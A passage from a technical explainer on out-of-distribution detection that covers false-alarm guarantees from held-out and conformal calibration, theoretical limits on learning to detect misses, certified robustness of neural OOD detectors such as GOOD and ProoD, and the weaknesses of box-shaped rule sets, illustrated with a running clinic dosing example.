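| 0.1 | fewer than 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | fewer than 100 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | fewer than 1,000 | 0.43 |
| 0 | no limit | no bound |

At λ₁ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees only about 84% coverage when 98% is requested, which is too loose to be useful in practice. Reducing the shortfall to one percentage point would take about two million training inputs. Oberst and colleagues also set λ₁ to 0 in several experiments, including the Iris illustration and the first opioid analysis, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

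The actual loss of coverage can be much smaller than the formula allows. In the second opioid analysis, with λ₁ at 0.01, coverage on held-out patients didn't fall below the requested level, though the formula would have allowed a drop of more than seven percentage points even with only 20 features.

### Testing the finished rules on held-back data

A much easier way to get a guarantee is to withhold a calibration set from the rule learner, then count how many calibration inputs the final rules flag. The number of candidates the search went through doesn't matter, because the calibration set is used to test only the final rule set.

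If the true false-alarm rate were 1% or more, the probability of seeing no flags in 299 independent inputs would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. Seeing no flags in 299 inputs therefore supports a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The clinic needs 473 inputs for the same conclusion if there is one flag, 628 if there are two and 913 if there are four. These sample sizes do not depend on the number of features or rules.

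The guarantee no longer holds if an engineer looks at the flagged inputs, loosens a rule and tests again on the same 299 inputs, because the rules have then been fitted to the calibration set. The clinic can compare several finished rule sets if it uses a larger sample. It needs 597 inputs to test 20 rule sets and trust any that raises no flags. The inputs must also be independent, so ten visits by each of 30 patients don't count as 300 inputs. The false alarm rate is an average over the whole population, so it can be low even when the rules fail for a small group. If 1% of patients are over 88 and the rules flag all of them and nobody else, the overall rate is still only 1%.

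### Conformal calibration for graded scores

A rule set answers yes or no, but many of the detectors described earlier produce a score, such as the distance to the nearest box or FERL's residual. Conformal calibration turns any such score into a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. If higher scores mean more unusual inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input with score s is

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least s) / (n + 1)

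where n is now the size of the calibration set. The detector flags the input if p ≤ β. The reasoning is the same as for the range bound, applied to one end of a single number. An in-distribution input is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it lands in the top share β with probability at most β.

*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, states the two requirements: the score must be trained without the calibration data, and the calibration inputs and the new input must be exchangeable. If scores never tie, the false-alarm rate can't be much below β either. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the lower limit, which is ⌊β(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) in this notation. With 999 calibration patients and β = 1%, both limits equal 1%, and the clinic flags a patient if at most nine calibration patients have scores at least as high.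 With 50 calibration patients, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so a detector with β = 1% would never flag anyone.

The 1% is also an average over calibration sets. About one clinic in 20 with 999 calibration patients would have a false alarm rate above 1.6%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the p-values of different test inputs are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. An unlucky threshold therefore affects every later patient. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) adjusts the p-values so that, with high probability, they hold for the calibration set actually drawn. For a single threshold, the counts from the previous section are enough. To be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is at most 1%, the clinic should flag a patient only if at most four of the 999 calibration scores match or exceed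 the patient's score. This lowers the average rate to 0.5%, but the clinic also detects fewer outliers.

The calibration set also needs to be free of outliers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they usually push the false-alarm rate below the chosen level and make the detector miss more outliers. Suppose ten of the clinic's 999 calibration patients are outsiders with very high scores. A new outsider who scores just below all ten has a p-value of at least 11/1,000, so the clinic can't flag that patient at β = 1%.

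Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. If the clinic calibrates in summer and older patients arrive in winter, the winter false-alarm rate can be far above 1%, and the clinic can't detect this from the calibration set. Strictly speaking, the winter patients are OOD, so the alarms are correct, though the clinic probably doesn't want them. *ConfHit* mentions extensions for shifts in the input distribution. These reweight the calibration data, which requires knowing or estimating how the population has changed.

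### Why none of this limits misses

Every proof so far uses only in-distribution data, so none of them bounds the miss rate. If a detector accepts any inputs, an OOD distribution can lie entirely inside the accepted region, and the miss rate is then 100%. Patient G, the 40-year-old on 31 mg with a different disease, is an OOD input in that region, and a hospital where every patient was like G would have such a distribution.

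Better rules can't eliminate misses if the two populations overlap. Suppose 70% of the other hospital's patients have the same distribution of ages and doses as the clinic's own. A detector with 95% coverage accepts 95% of those, and so at least 66.5% of all the other hospital's patients. Raising coverage raises this minimum.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, turn this into a general theory. They ask whether an algorithm that sees only in-distribution data can get close to the lowest possible risk, for every pair of distributions it might face. If a share π of future inputs are OOD, the risk (leaving aside errors among the known classes) is

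risk = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × miss rate

The algorithm is trained without OOD inputs, so it has no information about π and must produce the same detector whatever π is. That detector's risk, plotted against π, is a straight line. Fang and colleagues show that learning is possible only if the lowest achievable risk is also a straight line.

Overlap between the clinic's patients and OOD patients bends the graph of the lowest possible risk against π, the share of patients who are OOD. In the extreme case, the OOD patients have exactly the same ages and doses as the clinic's. The best detector then accepts everyone if π is 0.1 and flags everyone if π is 0.9, with a risk of 0.1 in each case. Using either detector in the other case raises the risk to 0.9, so no single detector is good in both. Therefore, no algorithm can learn OOD detection for all possible pairs of distributions, unless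 its detectors are so limited that they all make the same decisions.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the paper, proves that the problem also affects AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on π. The ranking that best separates the training data from one OOD distribution can be a poor ranking for another, and the algorithm has no information about which one it will be tested on.

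### Readable rules and the case without overlap

The 2024 paper shows that learning can be impossible even when the two distributions occupy regions that never overlap. It is impossible whenever the detectors can accept infinitely many inputs, at least one available detector would flag any given input, and the class of detectors has finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. In ordinary classification, by contrast, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible.

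Rule sets with a limited number of boxes over continuous features meet all three conditions. A single box in d features has a VC dimension of 2d, and rule sets with a fixed number of boxes also have a finite VC dimension. So no algorithm can reliably find nearly the best such rule set for every pair of non-overlapping distributions.

Yes-or-no features avoid the first condition, because 20 of them allow only 1,048,576 inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that learning is then possible, but the proof places a demand on any class of detectors that includes one that accepts every input and, for each input, at least one that flags it. Such a class must contain, for every nonempty set of inputs, a detector that accepts exactly that set. One of these sets contains the inputs with an even number of true features, and describing it takes 524,288 rules with 20 conditions each. The guarantee therefore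 doesn't apply to rule sets limited to a readable length.

The requirement is this strict because the guarantee has to cover every non-overlapping pair. If only a finite number of in-distribution distributions are possible and the features are bounded, Fang and colleagues need only a "compatibility" condition. For each in-distribution distribution, one detector must be nearly the best both at accepting its inputs and at flagging every OOD distribution that could accompany it. This condition is necessary and sufficient, but checking it requires specifying which OOD distributions are possible.

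### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Garov and Chaudhuri give a more hopeful account, but they first prove a stronger negative result. They show that non-overlap alone isn't enough even if the detector can accept any region, so the obstacle can't be a lack of suitable detectors. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and a detector that guards against all of them has to flag nearly everything. For every learning rule, there is some pair on which its expected risk is at least π(1 − π), where π is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If π is 10%, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of accepting every input.

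The same proof disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever the class contains a perfect detector. The counterexample is a class of detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. The class has VC dimension 1, but no sample of accepted numbers reveals which number the detector rejects.

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of guarantee. With a uniform guarantee, a number of training inputs fixed in advance is enough for every distribution. With a non-uniform guarantee, the algorithm can keep collecting data until it meets a stopping condition, and the number of inputs it needs can depend on the distribution. The table shows what they prove when the two regions don't overlap.

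| Further assumption | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| The regions are more than a known distance apart | yes | if the in-distribution region has a known maximum size |
| One distribution has a density that can't change abruptly, with known limits | yes | if the in-distribution region has a known maximum size |
| The in-distribution region is convex (no dents or gaps), with two or more features | no | no |
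| It is convex and the distribution has a density | yes | no |

If the in-distribution and OOD regions are a known distance apart, the algorithm accepts every input within that distance of a training input. No OOD input can be that close, so there are no misses, and false alarms become rarer as the sample grows. If the algorithm accepted a box around each training input instead of a ball, it would be a rule set with one rule per training input, which would be too long for anyone to read. The algorithm can also need a vast amount of data. If each of ten features spans ten times the known distance, there are ten billion cells of that width. For a distribution spread evenly over them, the algorithm would need training inputs in or near most of the cells to keep false alarms rare.

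When the in-distribution region is convex, the algorithm accepts the convex hull of the training inputs. The region contains the whole hull, so again there are no misses. Garov and Chaudhuri show why this approach needs the data distribution to have a density. If nearly all the data lie exactly on a circle, the hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points, so the algorithm rejects nearly all future inputs.

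The same reasoning gives a uniform guarantee for a single readable rule, the box from the training minima to the training maxima. Suppose the in-distribution region is itself a box and no OOD input falls inside it. The training box can't extend beyond the true one, so its miss rate is 0, and the range bound limits its average false-alarm rate to 2d / (n + 1). The first clinic satisfies neither assumption. Its true region isn't a box, because its doctors limit the dose for older patients, and an OOD input, Patient G, falls inside the region.

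The convexity assumption fails in the same way for the second clinic, where the convex hull includes the gap between the younger and older groups. Choosing two boxes could fix that, but only if the true region consists of two boxes. A calibration set can show that the boxes aren't too small, but not that they are too large, because it has no inputs in the excess region.

### What the batch method can claim

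The batch method of De Bernardi and colleagues, like the range bound, needs no distributional assumptions, but that alone doesn't give it a guarantee. Both its rules and its 50 baseline batches come from training data, so the rules may fit those batches better than new ones. If they do, a new batch isn't exchangeable with the baseline batches, even if its inputs come from the same distribution.

If the rules came from separate data, the ranking argument would apply to their single-batch version. Given 51 exchangeable batches, each is equally likely to be the new one. When each is compared with the other 50, at most two can have most of their distances on any one metric outside the range set by the others, one because its distances are too large and one because they are too small. (Two batches can't both have distances that are too large, because each would have to exceed the other's.) With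 three metrics, at most six of the 51 can raise an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is at most 6/51, or about 12%. This is the bound 2d / (n + 1) again, with metrics in place of features and batches in place of patients.

A 12% limit on the chance of a false alarm per batch is weak, and lowering it to 1% would take 599 baseline batches, or about three million inputs at 5,000 per batch. Using one metric and flagging only large distances would reduce that to 99 batches. A sliding window raises the overall chance of a false alarm because it repeats the test after every input, and the limit applies to each test separately.

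The version that compares ten new batches lacks even this protection, because its baseline groups overlap and a group of entirely new batches is not exchangeable with them. De Bernardi and colleagues justify that version's bell curves with the central limit theorem. The theorem makes the curves a reasonable approximation for large batches but doesn't limit the false-alarm rate.

Unlike a single-input detector, the batch method has a provable limit on how often it misses a large enough shift. In a batch of 5,000 independent inputs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the share of inputs that satisfy a rule within two percentage points of its expected value with 95% probability. If a new population satisfied one rule 25 percentage points more often than the training population did, the l1 distance to nearly every training batch would be at least 0.21. That is above the engine baseline's upper limit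 of 0.20, so the detector would flag the batch with a probability of about 95% or more.

This works even if every input in the batch could have come from the training population. The guarantee doesn't cover a population that satisfies every rule as often as the training population did, however large the batch.

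## How the guarantees of neural detectors compare

Limits on false alarms and misses apply to whole populations of inputs. A detector can also have guarantees about individual inputs: that it flags every input far enough from the training data, or that a flagged input stays flagged after any small change. A set of boxes on raw features has both properties almost by definition, but a neural detector has them only if someone designs or trains it to.

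### Confidence far from the data

Many neural classifiers are ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with 0. Suppose the first clinic swaps its logistic regression for an invented network with two such neurons, which looks only at the dose:

z = 0.3 × max(0, dose − 15) − 0.25 × max(0, dose − 25) − 1.5

The probability of a side effect is again p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

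| Dose (mg) | z | Probability of a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 40 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 58 | 3.15 | 96% |
| 100 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 200 | 10.25 | 99.996% |

The graph of z has three straight pieces. It is flat up to 15 mg, rises steeply from 15 to 25 mg, and then rises by only 0.05 per milligram. The last piece never ends, so the probability still approaches 100%.

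*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the same thing happens with any number of features. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class's output changes at a constant rate. A straight path away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, one class's output grows faster than the others, so its probability approaches 100%.

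The theorem covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have outputs with identical slopes in the same region. The clinic's network breaks this condition below 15 mg, where z stays at −1.5 and the confidence in "no side effect" stays at 82%. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine such ties in a normally trained network. Dividing all the outputs by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but the overconfidence returns at larger inputs. If the clinic halves z, the probability at 100 mg drops to 93%, but at 200 mg it is back above 99%.

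The clinic's box flags both 41 mg and 41,000 mg. More generally, if every rule sets an upper and a lower limit on every feature that can grow indefinitely, any input far enough away breaks a limit in every rule. One rule with a missing limit is enough to lose this guarantee. If R1 lost its condition "dose at most 40", the rule set would accept a 50-year-old on any dose above 8 mg, however strict R2 was. Leaves without limits in an ordinary decision tree have the same defect, as do rules from which OverRule drops a limit to reduce its penalty.

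A neural classifier can regain the property if its output depends on distance from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each hidden unit responds to inputs near one stored training input, and its response fades with distance. Far from all of them, the class outputs become nearly equal, so each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues show that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training input satisfies

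r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln( α / ln(1 + Kε) )

Here γ controls how quickly the responses fade, and α is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With two classes, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.01, r is 2.5. Any input more than 2.5 units from all the training data therefore gets probabilities between 49% and 51%. However, an ordinary patient near the decision boundary also gets about 50%, so a threshold on confidence would flag both, while a box distinguishes between them.

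Another option is to add an explicit model of where the data lie. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) describes an earlier method, CCU, that attaches mixtures of bell curves to the classifier. The classifier's confidence provably falls with distance from the training data, but the mixtures are too crude to guarantee anything about images close to that data.

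For images, the guarantee about distant inputs matters less, because pixel values stay within a fixed range. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) multiplied one image's pixel values by increasingly large numbers. The confidence of standard detectors dipped and then rose, while that of three detectors with proofs fell to 1/K. They point out that this need not improve detection in practice, since engineers normally scale all inputs to a fixed range. Doses and packet sizes have no natural limit, but a system can impose one by rejecting extreme values, which amounts to putting a box in front of the network.

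### The exact distance to a rule set

Inputs far from a box are easy to handle. An input just outside it is harder, because a measurement error or a deliberate change could move it inside. The smallest such change is simple to calculate.

In the largest-coordinate measure, an input's distance to the box is the largest amount by which any feature falls below its lower limit or exceeds its upper one, with 0 for a feature within both. The point (12, 4) is 2 above the upper limit of the box [0, 10] × [0, 5] on the first feature and within the limits on the second, so its distance is 2. The point stays flagged if each coordinate changes by less than 2.

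For several boxes, the distance is the smallest of the distances to each box. Adding the box [13.5, 20] × [5, 9] would reduce the distance from 2 to 1.5, because the point misses the new box by 1.5 in one dimension and 1 in the other. An extra rule can never increase the distance, so a rule set that covers more of the space gives weaker protection to the inputs it still flags.

*On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) gives this calculation for the leaves of a decision tree, and versions for other measures of distance. Its running time is proportional to the number of boxes times the number of features. If each of Fu and colleagues' 15,850 rules had limits on 50 features, the calculation would need about 800,000 comparisons, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

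In the first section, the 85-year-old on 38 mg was 0.22 from R1, with each feature divided by the width of its training range. That distance guarantees that the patient stays flagged if the recorded age is wrong by less than 16 years and the dose by less than 8 mg. The dose could be wrong by almost 18 mg, since R2 accepts nothing above 20 mg. The distance is exact for the chosen measure, but it gives only the largest safe change when the same scaled limit applies to every feature.

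The calculation is this simple because an input needs to satisfy only one rule. A random forest adds up votes from all its trees, so the verifier has to consider combinations of leaves. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) finds the smallest change that alters a single tree's prediction in time proportional to the tree's size, but notes that the same problem is NP-complete for an ensemble, so no known method is fast in every case. Rules whose weights are added together, like those of Kirchheim and Ortmeier, raise a similar difficulty.

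Accepted inputs need more care than flagged ones, because an accepted input can leave its box and still be accepted if it moves into a neighbouring one. For example, if the rules accept the intervals 0 to 10 and 10 to 20, the value 9 is only 1 from the edge of its interval, but it stays accepted after any change of up to 9. The distance to the edge of the current box is therefore a safe guarantee, but not always an exact one.

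### Certifying a neural detector

Small changes matter more for neural detectors because they can be invisible and still reverse the result. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) tested a classifier for CIFAR-10 photos that was also trained to be unsure about a large collection of other images. Its confidence separated CIFAR-10 from photos of house numbers with an AUROC of 97.6%. After an attack changed each pixel of the house-number photos by at most 1% of its range, the AUROC fell to 3.7%.

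If an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Meinke and colleagues found that better attacks broke two published defences. A certificate rules this out by giving an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for every altered version within a stated distance of the original image.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compute this limit with interval bound propagation. The method starts with a range for each input and works out the possible range of each neuron, layer by layer. To find a neuron's upper limit, it multiplies positive weights by the upper limits from the previous layer and negative weights by the lower limits. The clinic's two-neuron network shows both the method and its weakness, for a dose of 58 mg that may be wrong by up to 2 mg:

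1. The dose is between 56 and 60 mg.
2. The first neuron, max(0, dose − 15), is between 41 and 45. The second, max(0, dose − 25), is between 31 and 35.
3. The upper limit of z is 0.3 × 45 − 0.25 × 31 − 1.5 = 4.25, and the lower limit is 0.3 × 41 − 0.25 × 35 − 1.5 = 2.05.

The certified upper limit on the probability is 98.6%, but the true maximum is 96.3%. The limit is too high because the calculation combines the first neuron's value at 60 mg with the second neuron's value at 56 mg, and these two values cannot occur together. Such errors can build up over many layers.

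In this example, the certificate only confirms that the network is overconfident. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD, therefore trains the network to keep the upper limit on its confidence low around a large collection of OOD images. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, the confidence of one of their CIFAR-10 networks was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% in every class, even if each pixel changed by up to 1% of its range. With ten classes, the highest confidence can't be lower than 10%. A detector that accepted only images with a confidence of at least 50% would flag every such version of the photograph.

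GOOD restricts the whole classifier to shallow networks, because the intervals become too wide in deep ones. Meinke and colleagues avoid this in ProoD by leaving the classifier unrestricted and adding a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability q that an input is in-distribution. The final probability of a class is

p = q × (classifier's probability) + (1 − q) × 1/K

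The classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so the final confidence is at most 1/K + q × (K − 1)/K, and only q needs a certified upper limit. With ten classes and a limit of 0.2 on q, the confidence is at most 28%, even if an attack makes the classifier completely certain.

ProoD also removes the overconfidence on distant inputs. The discriminator's last layer multiplies nonnegative activations by negative weights. Those activations grow without limit far from the data, under a mild condition that held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked. As they grow, q approaches 0 and the final probabilities approach 1/K.

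Both papers summarise their certificates with a guaranteed AUROC, which uses the certified upper limit on the confidence for each OOD image and the actual confidence for each in-distribution image. Every detector without a certificate gets 0%. The table shows selected results, with the accuracy of an ordinary network from the same paper in brackets.

| Detector | In-distribution images | Accuracy | OOD images | Largest pixel change | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
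|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.7% (99.4%) | handwritten letters | 30% | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| GOOD | house numbers (SVHN) | 96.3% (95.5%) | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| GOOD, partial | CIFAR-10 | 90.1% (90.1%) | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% (95.0%) | house numbers | 1% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | 77.2% (77.4%) | house numbers | 1% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
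| ProoD | nine types of animal | 97.3% (96.3%) | flowers | 1% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

GOOD loses more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the accuracy column suggests. It matched an ordinary network of the same design, but that design reached only 90.1%, compared with 95.0% for the deeper network in Meinke and colleagues' paper, so the real loss is closer to five percentage points. ProoD loses almost no accuracy, though its guarantees are weak on CIFAR-100.

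The third row uses a partial version of GOOD, which applies the worst-case limit during training only to the 80% of OOD images where it is easiest to satisfy. Applying the limit to all the OOD images raised the guaranteed AUROC to 54.2% but cut the ordinary AUROC from 85.6% to 70.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues' OOD training images still included some objects from CIFAR-10 classes, so a network trained to be unsure about all of these images also became unsure about real CIFAR-10 images.

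A guaranteed AUROC assumes the worst possible change to every OOD image, so a value near 50% doesn't mean that the detector is guessing. But it is too weak to rely on at a practical threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that no method available to them gave a useful limit on the share of altered OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution ones. Franco and colleagues later averaged this limit over several test sets for CIFAR-10, including random noise, and got 72% for GOOD and 100% for ProoD. ProoD's certificates therefore did not rule out the detector accepting every altered OOD image.

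The certificates also apply only to the images that someone checks. A different OOD dataset could have a much lower guaranteed AUROC, and an OOD image that the network accepts gets no protection. Rules don't protect against accepted OOD inputs either, since Patient G is inside R1 and has a distance of 0.

### Smoothing and later methods

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks that are too deep for interval bounds. It averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. This average can change only gradually as the input changes, whatever the network's architecture. Franco and colleagues use this in DISTRO, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. DISTRO puts an image denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps its discriminator. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and it has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on a random sample.

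For CIFAR-10, Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% for DISTRO under this type of certificate, compared with 52.4% for ProoD, at almost the same accuracy. These figures are not worst cases in the sense of the table above. The certificate formula gives no limit when the smoothed confidence is 50% or less, and Franco and colleagues gave such images a score of 0. An OOD image without a certificate therefore counts as perfectly detected. They also replaced the confidence on in-distribution images with its upper limit, which makes in-distribution and OOD images look further apart.

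Networks whose output can't change faster than their input offer a closer equivalent of the distance to a box. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) trains such a network to estimate an input's distance from the edge of the data. If the output is 2 above the threshold, no change to the input smaller than 2 can bring it below. Computing this guaranteed distance takes a single run of the network, but it may be smaller than the true distance, whereas the calculation for boxes is exact.

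More recently, *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) extended certificates from randomized smoothing to anomaly detection in time series. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) also use noisy copies in their detector, ROSS, which they present in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. ROSS takes the median score of the copies and measures how much the scores vary, because they found that scores vary more for OOD images. They report an AUROC under attack up to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. They describe this resistance as empirical, not proven, so a better attack might still get past ROSS.

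### False alarms

Rules have no such advantage in limiting false alarms. Conformal calibration uses only the rank of a new input's score among the calibration scores, so it gives the same limit on the false alarm rate whether the score is a distance to the nearest box or a neural network's uncertainty.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes that studies of this guarantee consider classifiers, where one set of features describes the whole input and all in-distribution inputs come from a single distribution. A network that finds several objects in one photograph doesn't meet these conditions, and replacing its score with rules would not change that. The plain box is slightly more convenient because its range bound needs no calibration set.

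### When rules rest on a network

Rules over concepts or activations keep their exact logic, but the distance to a box is measured in the network's outputs instead of the raw input. In Henzinger and colleagues' example, a neuron has a value of 0.45 and an upper limit of 0.39. The activation must fall by at least 0.06 before the monitor accepts the image, but we can't tell from this how much the image must change.

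Suppose the neuron computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 20. Changing every pixel by 0.003, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary 256-level digital image, can then change the sum by as much as 0.06. Yahiaoui and colleagues also point out that how far activations exceed their limits has no direct geometric meaning in the input space.

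An engineer can recover a guarantee about the image by verifying the network as well. Interval bounds give a box containing every activation that a small change to the image could produce. If this box doesn't touch the monitor's boxes for any class the network could predict, the monitor will flag every such version of the image. An exact answer is much harder to get because, as Yahiaoui and colleagues show, one box over activations in a ReLU network can correspond to many separate pieces of the input space. The number of pieces can reach 2ⁿ, where n is the number of monitored values whose limits lie on opposite sides of 0. With n = 20, that is about a million pieces for a single rule.

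The guarantee about distant inputs can fail too. The accepted region is bounded if the monitor limits the first layer's weighted sums and those sums determine the input, but it may be unbounded if the monitor limits only the values after the ReLU step. In the clinic's network, max(0, dose − 15) is 0 for every dose below 15 mg, so a limit on that value can't exclude any of them. Yahiaoui and colleagues also divide many of their measurements by the overall size of the layer's response, which makes the monitor less sensitive to scale. If multiplying an input by 1,000 multiplies all the responses by about 1,000, this division cancels the change.

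Concept rules depend on the network in the same way. If a small change to the pixels of a blue stop sign makes the colour network classify it as red, the stop-sign rule no longer raises an alarm. A certificate for the whole detector would have to cover each concept network whose output the rule uses.

| Guarantee | Assumptions | Rule detector | Neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every input far enough from the data | Features can grow without limit | Yes on raw features, if every rule has both limits on every such feature | Not from the confidence of an ordinary ReLU classifier; possible with distance or density terms, or with ProoD's discriminator |
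| A flagged input stays flagged after a small change | The change is below a stated size | Exact distance for boxes on raw features; rules on concepts or activations also need a verified network | Certificates from interval bounds, smoothing or limits on how fast the output can change; often too loose at practical thresholds |
| Average false-alarm rate is at most β | Calibration and new inputs are exchangeable | Yes, by calibration | Yes, by the same calibration |
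| Miss rate is below a stated level | Restrictions on the OOD data, such as a known gap from the in-distribution region | None without such restrictions | None without such restrictions |

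## Conditions under which rule sets fail

A rule set can accept most of the OOD inputs it receives even if it has a proven limit on false alarms and an exact distance for every flagged input. It can also start flagging ordinary inputs when the population changes.

### Correlated features

Suppose features x and y both run from 0 to 1, and the training data evenly fill the band where x and y differ by at most 0.1. The band has an area of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so the box around it is 81% empty. An input with x = 0.1 and y = 0.9 is far outside the band, but the box accepts it.

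Using more boxes reduces the empty space slowly. If we cut the range of x into equal intervals and put a box around the data in each, we get these results:

| Boxes | Accepted area | Share of it that is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.235 | 19% |

Each additional correlated pair of features multiplies the number of boxes. With three pairs like this one that are independent of each other, using five boxes per pair requires 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 rules over the six features, and the region they accept is still 85% empty.

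The false-alarm rate does not reveal this problem, but an engineer can detect it by shuffling the values of each feature separately among the calibration inputs, which keeps each feature's range but destroys the correlations between features. The single box accepts nearly all the shuffled inputs and the five boxes accept about 37%, while a perfect description of the band would accept about 20%.

Separate ranges for x and y can accept empty corners outside the band where the data lie. Adding the linear condition "x − y between −0.1 and 0.1" removes these corners and describes the band exactly. In *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (2020), Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues learn such arithmetic constraints from training data. In their smallest example, the data are the points (1, 1.1), (2, 1.7) and (3, 3.2). Separate limits on the two features accept (0, 4) and (4, 0), which don't follow the trend.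 Limits on x − y and x + y reject both points and shrink the accepted area from 46 to 11.

The method finds its weighted sums of features with a variant of principal component analysis, which ranks such sums by how much they vary. The sums that vary least are the most useful here, because a sum that is almost constant in training allows narrow limits. Analysts normally keep the sums that vary most. The limits for each sum are four standard deviations above and below its training mean. If an input exceeds a limit by d and the sum's standard deviation is σ, the violation is 1 − exp(−d/σ). The outlier score is a weighted average of the violations, with more weight on the sums that vary least.

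Fariha and colleagues tested the method on airline records. They trained a linear model to predict delays from flights that land later in the day than they take off. These flights satisfy the constraint that arrival time minus departure time minus duration is close to 0. The dataset has no arrival date, so a flight that leaves at 22:30 and lands at 06:10 appears to arrive about 16 hours before it departs, and the result is −1,438 minutes. The average violation was 0.02% for new daytime flights and 27.68% for overnight ones, and the model's mean error rose from 18.9 to 80.5. This example suits the method unusually well because the constraint and the linear model failed for the same reason, the missing arrival date, and recording it would have fixed both.

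The price is readability. The constraint that the program actually learned was

0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance ≈ 0

The formula combines the sensible statements that a flight lasts as long as the clock times imply and that each mile takes about 0.12 minutes. Few readers would recognise either statement in the formula, but an engineer who does could enter them as separate rules.

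Linear constraints also miss curved relationships, and one set of constraints fits badly when groups in the data follow different trends. The method therefore learns separate constraints for each value of a categorical feature, such as a person's name or type of activity. In a test with motion-sensor records from 15 people, these constraints detected a growing change as one person after another switched activity, while a comparison method that used one set of constraints for everybody did not. But separate constraints for every category make the description much longer.

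### Many features

A box fits worse as the number of features grows, even when the features are uncorrelated. The table's second column is for data that evenly fill a ball, enclosed by a box that touches it on every side. The third column is a separate calculation for independent features, where the rule keeps the middle 98% of each feature's values.

| Features | Share of the box outside the ball | In-distribution inputs flagged after trimming |
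|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 4% |
| 5 | 84% | 10% |
| 10 | 99.75% | 18% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 64% |

Rules that set a lower and upper limit on each feature can accept inputs that are far from all the data. Suppose the data fill a ball and the limits form the smallest box around it. With ten features, an input that is 60% of the way from the centre to the upper limit on every feature is inside the box, but its distance from the centre is 0.6 × √10, or about 1.9, times the ball's radius. A limit on that distance would catch the input, but the explanation would then be "moderately high on ten features", which is much less helpful than a single broken condition.

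Trimming extreme values from each feature's range causes too many false alarms. If a rule checks 50 independent features and each trimmed range excludes 2% of patients, the rule flags 64% of them. It would flag only 2% if the same patients had extreme values on every feature, and everybody if no patient had more than one extreme value. The only practical way to find the actual rate is to measure it on a calibration set.

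Trimming less reduces false alarms. Keeping the middle 99.9% of each of 50 independent features flags about 5% of in-distribution inputs. But that leaves 0.05% in each tail, which is one patient in a training set of 2,000, so the limits again depend on the most extreme records. Raising an alarm only when an input breaks several of the trimmed limits also reduces false alarms. With 50 independent features each trimmed to the middle 98%, requiring at least four broken limits lowers the false alarm rate from 64% to 1.8%, but the rule set would then accept a patient on 5,800 mg whose other 49 values were normal.

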